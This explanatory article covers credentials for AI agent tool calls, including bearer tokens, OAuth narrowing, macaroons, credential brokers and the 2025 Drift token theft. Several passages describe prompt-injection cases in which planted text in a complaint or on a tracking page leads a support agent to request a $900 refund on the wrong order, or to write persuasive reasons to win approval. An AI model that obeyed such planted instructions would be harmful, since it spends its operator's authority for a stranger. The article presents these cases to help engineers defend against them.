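# Short-lived, proof-of-possession credentials for AI agent tool calls

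## Tool calls, access tokens and the ways tokens are stolen

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents answer customers, edit code and issue refunds, mostly through tool calls, which are requests to outside software, such as an API, to read data or take an action. Before acting on a request, that software has to check that the sender has permission. It usually does this by examining a credential, a string of characters sent with the request.

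The usual credential is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. A short-lived, proof-of-possession credential loses most of its value when copied, because it expires soon after the action it authorises and a server accepts it only with evidence that the sender holds a particular private key. Engineers can also limit the credential to one action on one target, and can withhold it from the agent by supplying a random reference that has no use elsewhere. The underlying standards come mostly from web and cloud security. Agents make token theft harder to prevent because they take instructions from text, some of which is written by strangers.

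### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop runs a support agent, and the shop owes a customer $40 on order 1187. The model works from its context, meaning all the text in front of it at that moment: the operator's instructions, the customer's message, and a list of available tools with a description of each. The model cannot send anything over a network. It produces text, and a tool call starts out as a piece of text in an agreed format, something like this:

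```
{"tool": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order": 1187, "amount": 40.00}}
```

The agent runtime is the program that runs the model in a loop, holds its context and carries out its tool calls. It reads this output, looks up what `refund_order` means, and sends a request to `https://pay.example/orders/1187/refunds`:

```
POST /orders/1187/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...
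Content-Type: application/json

{"amount": 40.00}
```

The token first appears on the third line. The runtime takes it from its own storage and attaches it, so the model neither writes that line nor needs to see it. The tool server, pay.example, checks the token, makes the refund and returns a result. The runtime adds the result to the context, and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way.

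On the network, an agent's tool call looks like any other program's call to a web API. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), treats an agent as a client application and describes most tools as wrappers around existing APIs. Many agents reach those tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that a client inside the agent application uses to find and call the tools an MCP server offers. The MCP server often has to call the real API in turn, with its own credential, and South found that developers mostly improvised that step. A single refund may therefore involve two tokens, stored in two places.

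### Where the token comes from

OAuth is the standard framework for giving one program limited access to another on somebody's behalf. It defines three software roles. The client, here the agent runtime, requests access. The authorization server grants or refuses the request, prompting a human where necessary, and issues the tokens. The resource server holds the data or performs the action; for refunds, this is pay.example. The *Authorization* specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the MCP client the OAuth client and the MCP server the resource server.

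The client presents an access token to the resource server. This token typically lasts for minutes or hours. The authorization server may also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which the client sends only to the authorization server to get a new access token. Refresh tokens spare the human from approving the same access every hour. They are also more useful to a thief, although an authorization server can make a stolen one harder to use by also requiring the client's own secret.

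Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which contain their own terms: a block of data, and the authorization server's signature over it. The data in the refund token might read:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer and `sub` is the party it issued the token to. The audience, `aud`, is the one server that should accept the token, and the scope is the set of actions the token permits. The last two numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, and they make this token valid for one hour, from 10:00 to 11:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. An ordinary JWT like this one is not encrypted, so anyone who holds it can read it, but changing a single character breaks the signature. The resource server can verify the signature quickly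 because it doesn't need to contact the authorization server. However, if the authorization server revokes the token at 10:10, a resource server that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until 11:00.

When the refund request arrives, pay.example checks the token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry time and scope, but not who sent the request. Although the `sub` field contains "support-agent", the server cannot tell whether the sender was the support agent. An exact copy of the token passes the same checks as the original, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. A credential with this property is called a bearer token.

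A bearer token is also sent more often than a password. A user types a password once, at login, but an MCP client must attach its token to every HTTP request, so an agent that makes three hundred calls in an afternoon sends its tokens three hundred times. Encryption protects the tokens in transit, but they are in plain text at both ends.

### Five attackers

The usefulness of a stolen or misused token depends on who holds it and where they are in the system. Five types of attacker cover most of the cases that matter for tool calls.

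In the simplest theft, someone copies the token from a log, from memory or from the model's context. Servers and proxies routinely log requests, crash reports contain chunks of memory, and anything that enters the context, such as a key that a developer pasted into the prompt or a tool printed, can end up in a saved transcript. A thief who finds the token above at 10:05 can use it from any computer to request refunds for the next 55 minutes. The scope `refunds:write` is not limited to order 1187 or to $40, so the thief can also request refunds for other orders and amounts, including on their own past orders.

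A malicious tool server can steal the tokens that agents send it. For example, if the support agent also prints return labels through labels.example, and a developer has reused one token for both services, whoever runs labels.example can replay that token to pay.example. An audience check prevents this, and MCP requires servers to make one, but the check helps only if the developer obtained a separate token for each server.

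An attacker who hijacks an agent never touches the token. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the two. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the operator had written them. For example, a customer might end a complaint with a paragraph stating that shop policy now allows a $900 refund on order 2291. If the model follows this instruction, the runtime attaches a valid token to the wrong request, and pay.example detects nothing wrong. South traces the weakness to the way people instruct agents. A click on a button clearly records what a user wanted, while an agent has to work out its authority from free text, scanned invoices and forwarded email threads.

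An attacker who runs code in the agent runtime, perhaps through a poisoned software library, has more options. They can read whatever the runtime can read, including a private key stored in a file. They can also send requests from the runtime's own machine, over its own connections, without copying anything.

The fifth attacker controls a compromised credential broker, a service that holds long-lived secrets and gives agents limited, temporary access instead of the secrets themselves. The broker is meant to keep these secrets out of many separate agents, but storing them together means one break-in can expose them all.

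### The Drift theft

In August 2025 a thief used tokens from such a collection. The sales-software company Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Drift's customers had used OAuth to connect it to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases. Drift stored the tokens for those connections in its Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment. Although Drift was not strictly a broker, it was attractive to a thief for the same reason, because a single supplier held tokens for hundreds of customers.

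Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and published the findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. From March to June 2025 the intruder had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, which hosts source code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and used the company's own GitHub access tokens to look for secrets. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. The published findings don't explain how the intruder got from GitHub to AWS. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant's annual review of its investigations, describes a common route in such cases, in which intruders scan source code for credentials that developers left in it, use those to enter the cloud account, and find refresh tokens there. Neither account involves prompt injection, and the intruder took Drift's tokens directly from storage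 without going through its model.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief was using the tokens against Salesforce by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. On 9 August the thief used tokens for a second integration, Drift Email, to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues judged that the thief mainly wanted more credentials, because the thief searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake.

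One victim, the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), reconstructed a timeline of its case. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 on 12 August and listed every type of record. Over the next few days the thief counted accounts and users, studied how the support team handled cases, and checked the system's request limit. The thief began the export at 11:11:56 on 17 August, finished it in three minutes and 22 seconds, and then deleted the export job to hide it. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its API tokens, which customers had presumably pasted into support tickets. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

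The number of organisations reached is less certain than the headlines suggest. Larsen and colleagues gave no count. The familiar figure comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations and repeated this to CyberScoop with the same qualifier. By November the identity company Okta had dropped the "potentially", writing in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that the thieves had compromised the applications of "700+ entities". Cloudflare wrote of hundreds of organisations. The safest reading is that the thieves held tokens for more than 700 organisations and took data from a large but unpublished share of them.

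The stolen tokens worked until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms that this ended the thief's access to Salesforce through Drift. At Cloudflare the thief had access for at least four and a half days. The investigators did not publish the date of the token theft or the tokens' lifetime, so it is unclear whether the thief held long-lived access tokens or kept renewing short-lived ones with refresh tokens. The result for the victims was the same either way, and Cloudflare first heard of the problem on 23 August, six days after its data was taken.

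Okta was also a Drift customer, and the thief tried a stolen token against its Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). This is about as close to a controlled comparison as a real theft allows, since the same thief with the same kind of token failed once the server checked the network address as well. Okta argues that DPoP, which ties a token to a private key, prevents such replay. Okta sells products that support DPoP, and it did not spell out that this protection depends on keeping the private key out of the thief's reach. If Salesloft had kept the private keys in the same AWS environment as the tokens, the thief could have taken both.

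Attackers used the same method again in the autumn of 2025, when they stole and replayed tokens from Gainsight, another supplier with access to its customers' Salesforce data. Microsoft (2026) reported that an intruder at the market-intelligence company Klue used credentials held there in the same way in June 2026. Microsoft found that in many of these cases the theft was hard to distinguish from the integration's normal activity. Such thefts are still a minority of break-ins. Of the 2025 cases for which Mandiant knew the starting point, 5% began with a compromised third party and 32% with a software flaw. But counting cases understates the effect of these thefts, because one break-in can reach hundreds of companies.

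In a parallel campaign, attackers obtained tokens without stealing them. They phoned employees, posing as IT support, and persuaded them to approve the attackers' own application, often a modified copy of a Salesforce data-export tool. Salesforce then issued the application a token. Binding that token to a private key would not have helped, because the attackers would have held the key.

Cloudflare used Drift's chat window to let website visitors contact the company. The credential behind it let its holder list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and export the text of its support cases in bulk. In 2025, Mandiant also found other integrations that held keys with broad privileges even though they needed very little access.

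## Permission for one action on one target

Drift's access to Cloudflare's Salesforce account was an example of ambient authority, where a program may use any permission it holds for any request without specifying which one it is using. The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable credential that identifies a target and grants permission to do something to it.

Under ambient authority, a program requests a refund on order 2291, and the server checks whether that program may issue refunds. In a capability system, the program must present a capability for order 2291, and it can't make a valid request unless someone has given it one. The support agent's `refunds:write` token is close to ambient authority because it works for every order in the shop.

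### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could tell the compiler to write debugging output to a file of their choice. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. One user learned the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

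Hardy couldn't find a faulty line in the compiler. The code was correct until someone added the directory permission. A check for the billing file's name would have missed the other sensitive files in SYSX, and a ban on the whole directory would have blocked users with good reasons to write there. The compiler had permissions from two sources, Tymshare and the user who ran it, and no way to indicate which it meant to use for a given file. The engineers added a way to choose between the two, then found programs that needed more than two. In a capability system, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass in one for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no such capability to pass in.

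An agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the support agent follows a link in a complaint to a courier's tracking page, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to refund $900 on order 2291. The agent is in the compiler's position. Its `refunds:write` permission corresponds to the compiler's permission for SYSX, and the order number, which the attacker supplies, corresponds to the name of the billing file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection in general as a variant of Hardy's problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the person who set the task.

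The agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect, because a web page can suggest the action as well as the target, while Tymshare's user could choose only a file name. Capabilities still help, because the page's author can write any order number but can't forge a capability for that order. If the runtime holds a capability only for order 1187, it can't act on order 2291. The model can still pick the wrong order if the runtime holds capabilities for both.

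An operating system can store capabilities like Hardy's where no program can copy them, but a token sent over a network is a string of characters that any program that reads it can copy. Someone who steals a narrow bearer token can use it, though only for the one refund.

### Five separate limits

Engineers who call a token "narrow" may mean any of five things, and a token that is narrow in one sense can be unrestricted in another.

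| Limit | Question it answers | Value for the refund | Where OAuth expresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of action? | `refunds:write` | `scope` string |
| Audience | Which server should accept the token? | pay.example | `resource` parameter, then `aud` in the token |
| Target resource | Which object on that server? | order 1187 | `authorization_details` |
| Limits on arguments | With what values? | at most $40 | `authorization_details` |
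| Number of uses | How many times? | once | no general field; the server has to keep count |

A scope is a label, and the API's developers decide what it covers. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) gives `email` and `channels:read` as examples of scopes that convey a type of access without indicating where it applies. This standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, lets the client add a `resource` parameter with the address where it intends to use the token. The parameter normally sets the token's audience. Its value is usually the base address of a whole API, such as `https://pay.example/`, rather than the address of one order.

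Requesting one token for several audiences can give it more permissions than intended. Suppose the runtime wants to read orders at pay.example and write labels at labels.example, so it requests the scopes `read` and `write` for both servers. Every scope applies at every server, so the token allows four combinations, including writing at pay.example. Either server could also replay the token at the other. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one resource per token. They recommend, but don't require, that the authorization server restrict the token's audience to that resource. The standard response has no field confirming which resource the authorization server accepted.

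For the order number and the amount, OAuth has rich authorization requests, RFC 9396. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replaced the bare label with a structured list called `authorization_details`. For the $40 refund it might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "https://pay.example/types/refund",
    "locations": ["https://pay.example/"],
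    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "order-1187",
    "maxAmount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "40.00"}
  }
]
```

Only `type` is mandatory. The standard also defines `locations`, `actions` and `identifier` as common fields that any API may use. The developers of pay.example would have to invent `maxAmount` and decide whether it means one refund of up to $40 or several that add up to $40. After approving the request, the authorization server can put the list in the signed token, next to the audience and expiry time. The list has no effect unless the developers also write code that compares it with the order number in the address and the amount in the body of each refund request. With that code in place, a request for $900 on order 2291 fails on both.

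Within one object, every action applies to every data type, just as every scope applies to every server when a request lists several of each. An object with the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos` therefore allows both actions on both data types. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects, and the token then allows only those two things. The authorization server must also reject any object with an unknown field. If a developer types `maxAmout`, the request fails, whereas a server that ignored the unknown field might issue a token with no limit on the amount.

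RFC 9396 (Lodderstedt et al.) defines no general way to tell whether one object allows less than another, because each API gives its fields their own meaning. For example, `write` might include `read` in one API but not in another. An authorization server therefore needs a separate rule for every type to guarantee that a new token is narrower than an old one. The client also needs to know which fields a type has. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that developers currently have to agree on this outside the protocol, and proposes a way for clients to look it up. Until something like that is in common use, an agent that discovers a new tool at run time may not know how to ask for a narrow permission.

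None of these fields limits the number of uses. A thief could present the $40 token ten times, and unless pay.example detected that it had already refunded the order, the shop would lose $400. To enforce a single use, the server has to record the unique identifier of each token it accepts and refuse that identifier until the token expires. If pay.example runs on twenty machines, they all need to share that record, or two copies that reach different machines at the same moment will both succeed. A strict check also rejects the agent's legitimate retry as a replay if the refund goes through but the reply gets lost. Servers usually handle this by storing the result and returning it for the same identifier, without making a second refund.

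### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

An agent that already has a broad token can trade it in. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), defined a request in which a client presents one token and asks for another. With line breaks and without the encoding that HTTP requires, a request for a refund token looks like this:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
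&subject_token=eyJhbGci...
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https://pay.example/
&scope=refunds:write
```

The subject token represents the party on whose behalf the client requests the new token. Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a vendor's guide to the standard, also lists an optional actor token, which represents the party that will do the work. A main agent that hands the refund to a sub-agent could use both tokens.

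Token exchange allows narrowing but doesn't enforce it. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, points out that a token can record a chain of delegations, but RFC 8693 treats the record as information only, so the standard doesn't force each agent to receive less permission than the one before. A flaw in the standard, disclosed to the OAuth working group in February 2026, also lets a compromised intermediary pair a subject token from one task with an actor token from another. The authorization server will then issue a properly signed token for a delegation that never took place. To fix this, Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every hop, which lets a server trace the chain back to the original consent.

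Transaction tokens protect the details of a request after it reaches the company that will carry it out. A large payment service might pass one refund through a fraud check, a ledger and a bank connection, and an intruder in any of them could alter the amount or reuse the caller's access token elsewhere. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a design in which the service's entry point exchanges the incoming access token for a signed token that describes this one transaction. The paper's example token contains the action "BUY", the stock "MSFT" and the quantity 100, and lasts six minutes. For the refund, the token would contain the order number and the $40. Each internal service passes the token on unchanged and can check the request against it.

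Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid using a transaction token as an access token, so the design does not narrow what the agent itself presents to pay.example. They also say that these tokens do not resist replay. An internal service can refuse a transaction identifier it has seen before, but they say this may not be feasible when copies of the service share no memory. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding information about the agent to the same type of token.

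The design is not yet a standard. The draft reached version 11 on 30 July 2026. By 21 August the working group had reached consensus on it, but the covering write-up was not yet done. The group is scheduled to send the draft to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards, in December 2026.

### Macaroons and Biscuit: narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Every OAuth method above requires contacting the authorization server. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, let the holder add restrictions offline. They rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short tag. Only someone with the key can compute the right tag for a message, and nobody can recover the key from the tag.

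Suppose pay.example has a secret key K and issues the shop a macaroon for refunds. The runtime then adds a restriction to order 1187 and another to $40:

```
T0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7041: refunds:write")
T1 = HMAC(T0, "order = 1187")
T2 = HMAC(T1, "amount <= 40.00")
```

Each tag is the key for the next one. The finished macaroon contains the three messages and the last tag, T2, but not K, T0 or T1. When pay.example receives the macaroon back, it recomputes all three tags, starting from K, and checks that the last one equals T2. It then checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

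A thief who wants to remove the $40 limit or change it to $900 needs T1, and would have to reverse HMAC to get it from T2. Anyone who has T2 can add a further restriction, such as an expiry time, by using T2 as the key. Adding `amount <= 900.00` would not raise the limit, because the request must satisfy every restriction on the list, including the $40 limit.

This avoids the comparison problem in RFC 9396. An extra condition can only remove requests from the permitted set, so nobody has to check whether the new token allows less than the old one. The server must, however, reject any restriction it can't interpret. The method also gives no protection if the original token is kept in the same place as the narrow copy. A runtime that keeps T0 in memory can still make any refund T0 allows, so somebody has to narrow the token before it reaches the agent.

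A server needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also issue new ones. If ten services check the same macaroons, a break-in at any of them exposes K. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which contains a fresh public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To add a restriction, the holder signs a new block with that private key, includes another fresh public key in the block, and passes on only the private key that matches it. Any server can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key, which cannot be used to issue tokens.

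Offline narrowing saves a round trip, but the issuer has no record of which narrower tokens exist or who holds them. It can cancel all the descendants of token 7041 at once, but it can't easily cancel just one. Sweeney instead uses a central server that checks every delegation and can revoke any branch immediately. For a small number of agents making refunds, the added control is probably worth the extra round trip. The trade looks less attractive for an agent that starts hundreds of sub-agents a minute.

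### Hard cases

Many APIs offer no permission narrower than `write`. A proxy can hold the `write` token, accept a narrower permission from the agent, check each request against it and make the call itself. Sweeney specifies a proxy whose permissions list the allowed operations, the folder they apply to and a maximum number of calls. This approach requires no change to the API, but the proxy has to interpret each request exactly as the API does. If an API accepts an order number in both the URL and the body, and the proxy checks only the URL while the API acts on the body, an attacker can use a permission for order 1187 to get a refund on order 2291. Anyone who steals the `write` token from the proxy and can reach the API directly can also do everything the token allows.

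It's also hard to write permissions for a task when nobody knows its steps. An agent asked to find out why a customer's parcels keep going missing, and to fix the problem, might change an address, reissue a label or make a refund. One answer is for the agent to start with very few permissions and request more as needed. In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026) propose that the tool server refuse a sensitive request and return a signed description of the operation, including the amount and recipient. The client takes this to the authorization server, which obtains any approval it needs and issues a token for that operation. The agent then repeats its request with the new token. In their example, a payment of £5,000, the token lasts two minutes. The proposal is an individual one, in its first version. One drawback is that an agent working overnight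 may stop at the first unexpected step and wait until morning.

Narrow permissions can also combine to allow something no one would have approved. One permission lets an agent read customer records, and another lets it send email. Each is reasonable, but together they let a hijacked agent email the customer list to a stranger. Similarly, if the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over $50, an agent with 25 separate permissions for $40 refunds can refund $1,000 without any manager seeing them.

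Each token check concerns a single request, so it can't catch either case. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) addresses a related attack, in which compromised agents pool their credentials to reach something that requires a higher level of trust. Zhou's system checks each agent's certificate separately, so two low-level certificates never count as a high-level one. But an agent allowed to read the records can still pass them to another allowed to send email. Preventing such combinations requires a component that records earlier calls and applies rules across them, such as a daily refund limit for each customer or a ban on outside email once an agent has read personal data. The second rule would also stop the support agent from emailing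 a customer about their own order, so someone has to write exceptions, and an attacker will look for gaps in them.

A hijacked agent may ask for exactly the permission the attacker wants. For example, after reading the hostile tracking page, it requests permission to refund $900 on order 2291, once, at pay.example. The request covers one action on one target, so a system that checks only for narrowness will grant it. The outcome depends on who or what decides on the request, and on whether they have evidence of the user's wishes besides what the agent tells them.

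Rosomakho and colleagues address part of this by showing the approver details from the tool server's signed description instead of the agent's own account, so the agent can't display a $40 refund while asking for $900. It can still ask for the $900, and a busy approver may agree. Hardy's solution goes further, because the permission comes with the user's choice of target. If a customer selects order 1187 on a web form, ordinary software can create a permission for that order and give it to the runtime, so the model never chooses which order the permission covers. This works well for forms and buttons, but much less well for free-text requests, where a model may have to work out which order the customer means.

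### The case for coarser scopes

The usual objection to fine-grained permissions is that they wear people out and break things. If an agent makes 300 calls in an afternoon and each takes ten seconds of someone's attention, the approvals alone take 50 minutes, and few people would read the last hundred carefully. According to Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), the person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to set up credentials for it, so nobody issues one per agent, and all the agents in an installation end up sharing a single credential. If a company requires fine-grained permissions but doesn't make them easy to get, its staff may work around them in the same way.

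But issuing more tokens doesn't have to mean more prompts. A manager can approve a policy once, such as refunds of up to $50 on orders belonging to the customer in the conversation, and software can then issue a separate token for each refund. OAuth already allows this. In one example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a user lets a client list accounts, read balances and transactions, and make a payment. The client then requests a token that can only list accounts, without a second prompt to the user. The original approval stays in place for later requests.

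The complaint about failures is harder to answer. A token for $40 fails if the total with tax is $43.20, and the agent then has to ask again or give up. Zehavi's draft would at least let the server return a standard error with instructions for obtaining the right permission. Hardy's experience supports both sides. Every restriction that engineers added to Tymshare's file rules broke some legitimate program, until the conditions for opening a file needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Yet KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy's company later built entirely on capabilities, was usually smaller than comparable systems, because capabilities replaced so many special rules. Hardy also warned that systems which added capabilities on top of their old rules sometimes got the worst of both, and most companies that adopt `authorization_details` will be adding it to an API built around scopes.

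It makes sense to begin with actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and access changes. Broad read permissions are also risky, even though a mistaken read changes nothing on the server, because the Drift thief needed only to read.

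## How a credential broker decides and issues

An agent that needs a separate permission for each action may need hundreds in an afternoon. A credential broker can issue them without sharing the long-lived secrets it holds.

A secrets vault also stores keys, checks who is asking and logs each request. But it hands over the key itself, and whoever receives the key can copy it and use it until someone revokes it. A broker keeps the key and either makes the call with it or uses it to get a weaker credential for the agent. *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, from Infisical, which makes both kinds of software, describes a broker as just another client of the secrets store. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their brokers vaults, so product names don't reliably show which kind of software a product is.

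*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes a complete design, from the agent's first request to the audit log. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and has no formal standing there. Hartman posted the first version on 29 March 2026, and it expired on 30 September, apparently without a later version. The design is still worth studying because it specifies what each component may do and how each one can fail.

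### From request to token

Before the support agent can ask for anything, it needs an identity the broker can check. Hartman uses SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identities, which are cryptographic identities for running programs. SPIRE, the software that issues them, checks the agent's machine and process, then gives it a certificate or signed token that lasts an hour by default. The identity names a user and a session, so two sessions of the same agent have different identities.

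To refund $40 on order 1187, the agent sends the broker a signed request, which Hartman calls a task request envelope. For the refund it might look like this:

```
{
  "envelope_version": "1.0",
  "agent_svid": "...",
  "request_id": "...",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:04:00Z",
  "target": {
    "service": "pay.example",
    "action": "refund.create",
    "resource": "order-1187",
    "scope": ["refunds:write"]
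  },
  "justification": {
    "task_id": "...",
    "description": "Customer was charged twice"
  },
  "ttl_seconds": 60,
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The `agent_svid` field contains the agent's identity, and `ttl_seconds` contains the token lifetime the agent requests. Hartman's format has no field for the amount, so the shop would have to add one to enforce the $40 limit.

The envelope goes to a policy component, which has no access to secrets. It verifies the agent's identity, checks the service, action and scope against the company's rules, and compares the request with the agent's past behaviour. It then signs a decision to approve, deny or escalate, and can approve a narrower scope than the agent requested. A hijacked agent can put anything in the envelope, so Hartman requires the policy software to convert each field to a fixed data type and never to build rules by joining pieces of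 text. Otherwise an order number like `1187 or true` might turn a rule about one order into a rule about all orders.

Most requests should not need a human. The policy component takes under 10 milliseconds to approve low-risk requests that fit the rules and the agent's usual pattern. If a request is riskier or unusual, a person gets a notification, and the broker denies the request if nobody answers within five minutes. For destructive or administrative actions, the approver must also use a security key or passkey, because Hartman does not accept codes from a text message or an authenticator app. The broker sends these requests to the team responsible for the agent, because that team knows what the agent normally does.

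To keep approvers from tiring, Hartman's broker limits how many approval requests each agent can make, forces a pause after a run of approvals, and occasionally presents a harmless request as suspicious to test whether the approver is paying attention. Hartman concedes that technical controls can't fully solve approver fatigue.

After the policy component approves a request, a separate delivery component issues the token. This component can access the secrets but makes no policy decisions, and it acts only on a signed approval. It fetches the long-lived key from the vault, uses it to obtain a token with the approved scope and lifetime, and then erases the key from memory. The agent can't renew the token and has to prove its identity again to get another.

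The broker logs every stage, from the request to the token's expiry. An entry records the agent's identity, the decision, the token's scope and lifetime, the name of any human approver, and a hash of the envelope (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the envelope). The log is on a separate system, where neither component can change or delete entries. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no tokens.

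### What the split protects

Hartman separated policy from delivery so that an attacker who compromises one doesn't get the other. An attacker who controls the policy component can't read any keys, but can still sign approvals that the delivery component will act on. If the attacker also controls an agent with a valid identity, they can collect short-lived tokens for anything the broker can issue. This is better than losing the keys, which would keep working after the company repaired the broker.

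The split protects much less against an attacker who controls the delivery component, because they can read the keys it handles without waiting for an approval. This is the only threat Hartman rates as critical. Erasing each key after use reduces the exposure, but the key must still be in memory briefly to obtain a token.

### Why the agent's reasons don't count

The envelope includes the agent's reason for the request, but Hartman forbids the policy component to use it because the model writes that text, and a hijacked model will write whatever is most likely to get the request approved. If the policy component were a language model, the attacker could try to persuade it. Hartman keeps the text so that investigators can later compare what the agent claimed with what it did.

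However, a hijacked agent's refund request may look just like one for a real double charge, and both will pass automatically if they fit the rules and the agent's usual pattern. Checking the shop's payment records could distinguish them, but the policy component in Hartman's design doesn't do this.

Manipulated reasons could still pose a risk under this rule, although Hartman says no such risk remains. When a request goes to a human, the approver sees the agent's reason next to the requested action, and a well-written reason could persuade a busy person. It would be safer to show the approver a description from the tool server, as Rosomakho and colleagues propose.

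### Proxying, minting or handing over the key

Hartman describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access.

| | Proxying the call | Minting a token | Handing over the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | Only what it needs to identify itself to the broker | A short-lived token for the service | The real, long-lived key |
| Main cost | An extra network hop on every call, and a proxy that must handle every API's format | Works only with services that can issue short-lived tokens | The broker has to get the key revoked after every task |
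| What an attacker in the agent runtime gains | Calls through the broker, within its rules | A token that works until it expires | The key, until revocation succeeds |

With proxying, the broker adds the real credential to the agent's request, forwards the request and returns the response. This works with any API, and the broker can inspect and log every call.

With minting, the broker uses its long-lived key to obtain a short-lived token, and the agent then calls the service directly. The method depends on the service:

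- On Amazon Web Services, the broker asks the Security Token Service (STS) to let it assume a role, which is a named set of permissions. STS returns temporary access keys. The broker can attach a session policy that removes permissions the task doesn't need.
- On Google Cloud, the broker impersonates a service account, an account that belongs to software instead of a person. It calls `generateAccessToken` to get a short-lived OAuth token for that account.
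- On GitHub, the company registers an integration called a GitHub App. The broker uses the app's private key to request an installation token, which it can limit to particular repositories.

A broker can also use token exchange with any service that supports it. In each case, the service determines how narrow the token's permissions can be. For example, GitHub can restrict a token to one repository but not to one pull request.

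The broker gives the agent the real key only when an old API offers no alternative. It schedules the key to be revoked at the end of the task, but if revocation fails, the agent has a key that works indefinitely. Hartman advises against handing over the real key in any new integration.

Hartman recommends minting as the default because it keeps ordinary traffic off the broker and the large cloud providers already do it at enormous scale. In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta (2026) argues that most companies should start with proxying. A minted token is still a secret in the agent's memory that someone can copy. Binding it to a private key with DPoP would solve this only if the authorization server issues bound tokens and the tool server checks them. Posta notes that GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the great majority of OAuth tokens for business software aren't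 checked this way. Posta's post promotes agentgateway, a proxy of this kind, but the argument doesn't depend on the product.

Hartman's own rules lead to the same conclusion. They require DPoP, and if a service can't check the DPoP proof, the broker's proxy checks it and adds the real credential. Applied strictly, these rules send calls to every service without DPoP through the proxy, so few services could use the recommended default. Yet Hartman also describes a minimum version of the broker without DPoP, whose agents would receive ordinary bearer tokens, which contradicts the requirement. Posta's order seems more practical until more services support DPoP.

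Some services also don't let the broker mint a token from an employee's company login. GitHub, for example, requires the employee's consent in a browser. Agentgateway handles this by rejecting the agent's first call and returning a link. Once the employee opens the link and approves access, the gateway stores the resulting access and refresh tokens under that employee's identity and adds the access token to later calls.

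### Brokers on offer in 2026

The brokers that Anthropic, OpenAI, Vercel and Cloudflare offer for agents all use proxying. A company that runs an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment for the agent's code, also controls the sandbox's network connection, so it can add credentials there without changing the tool.

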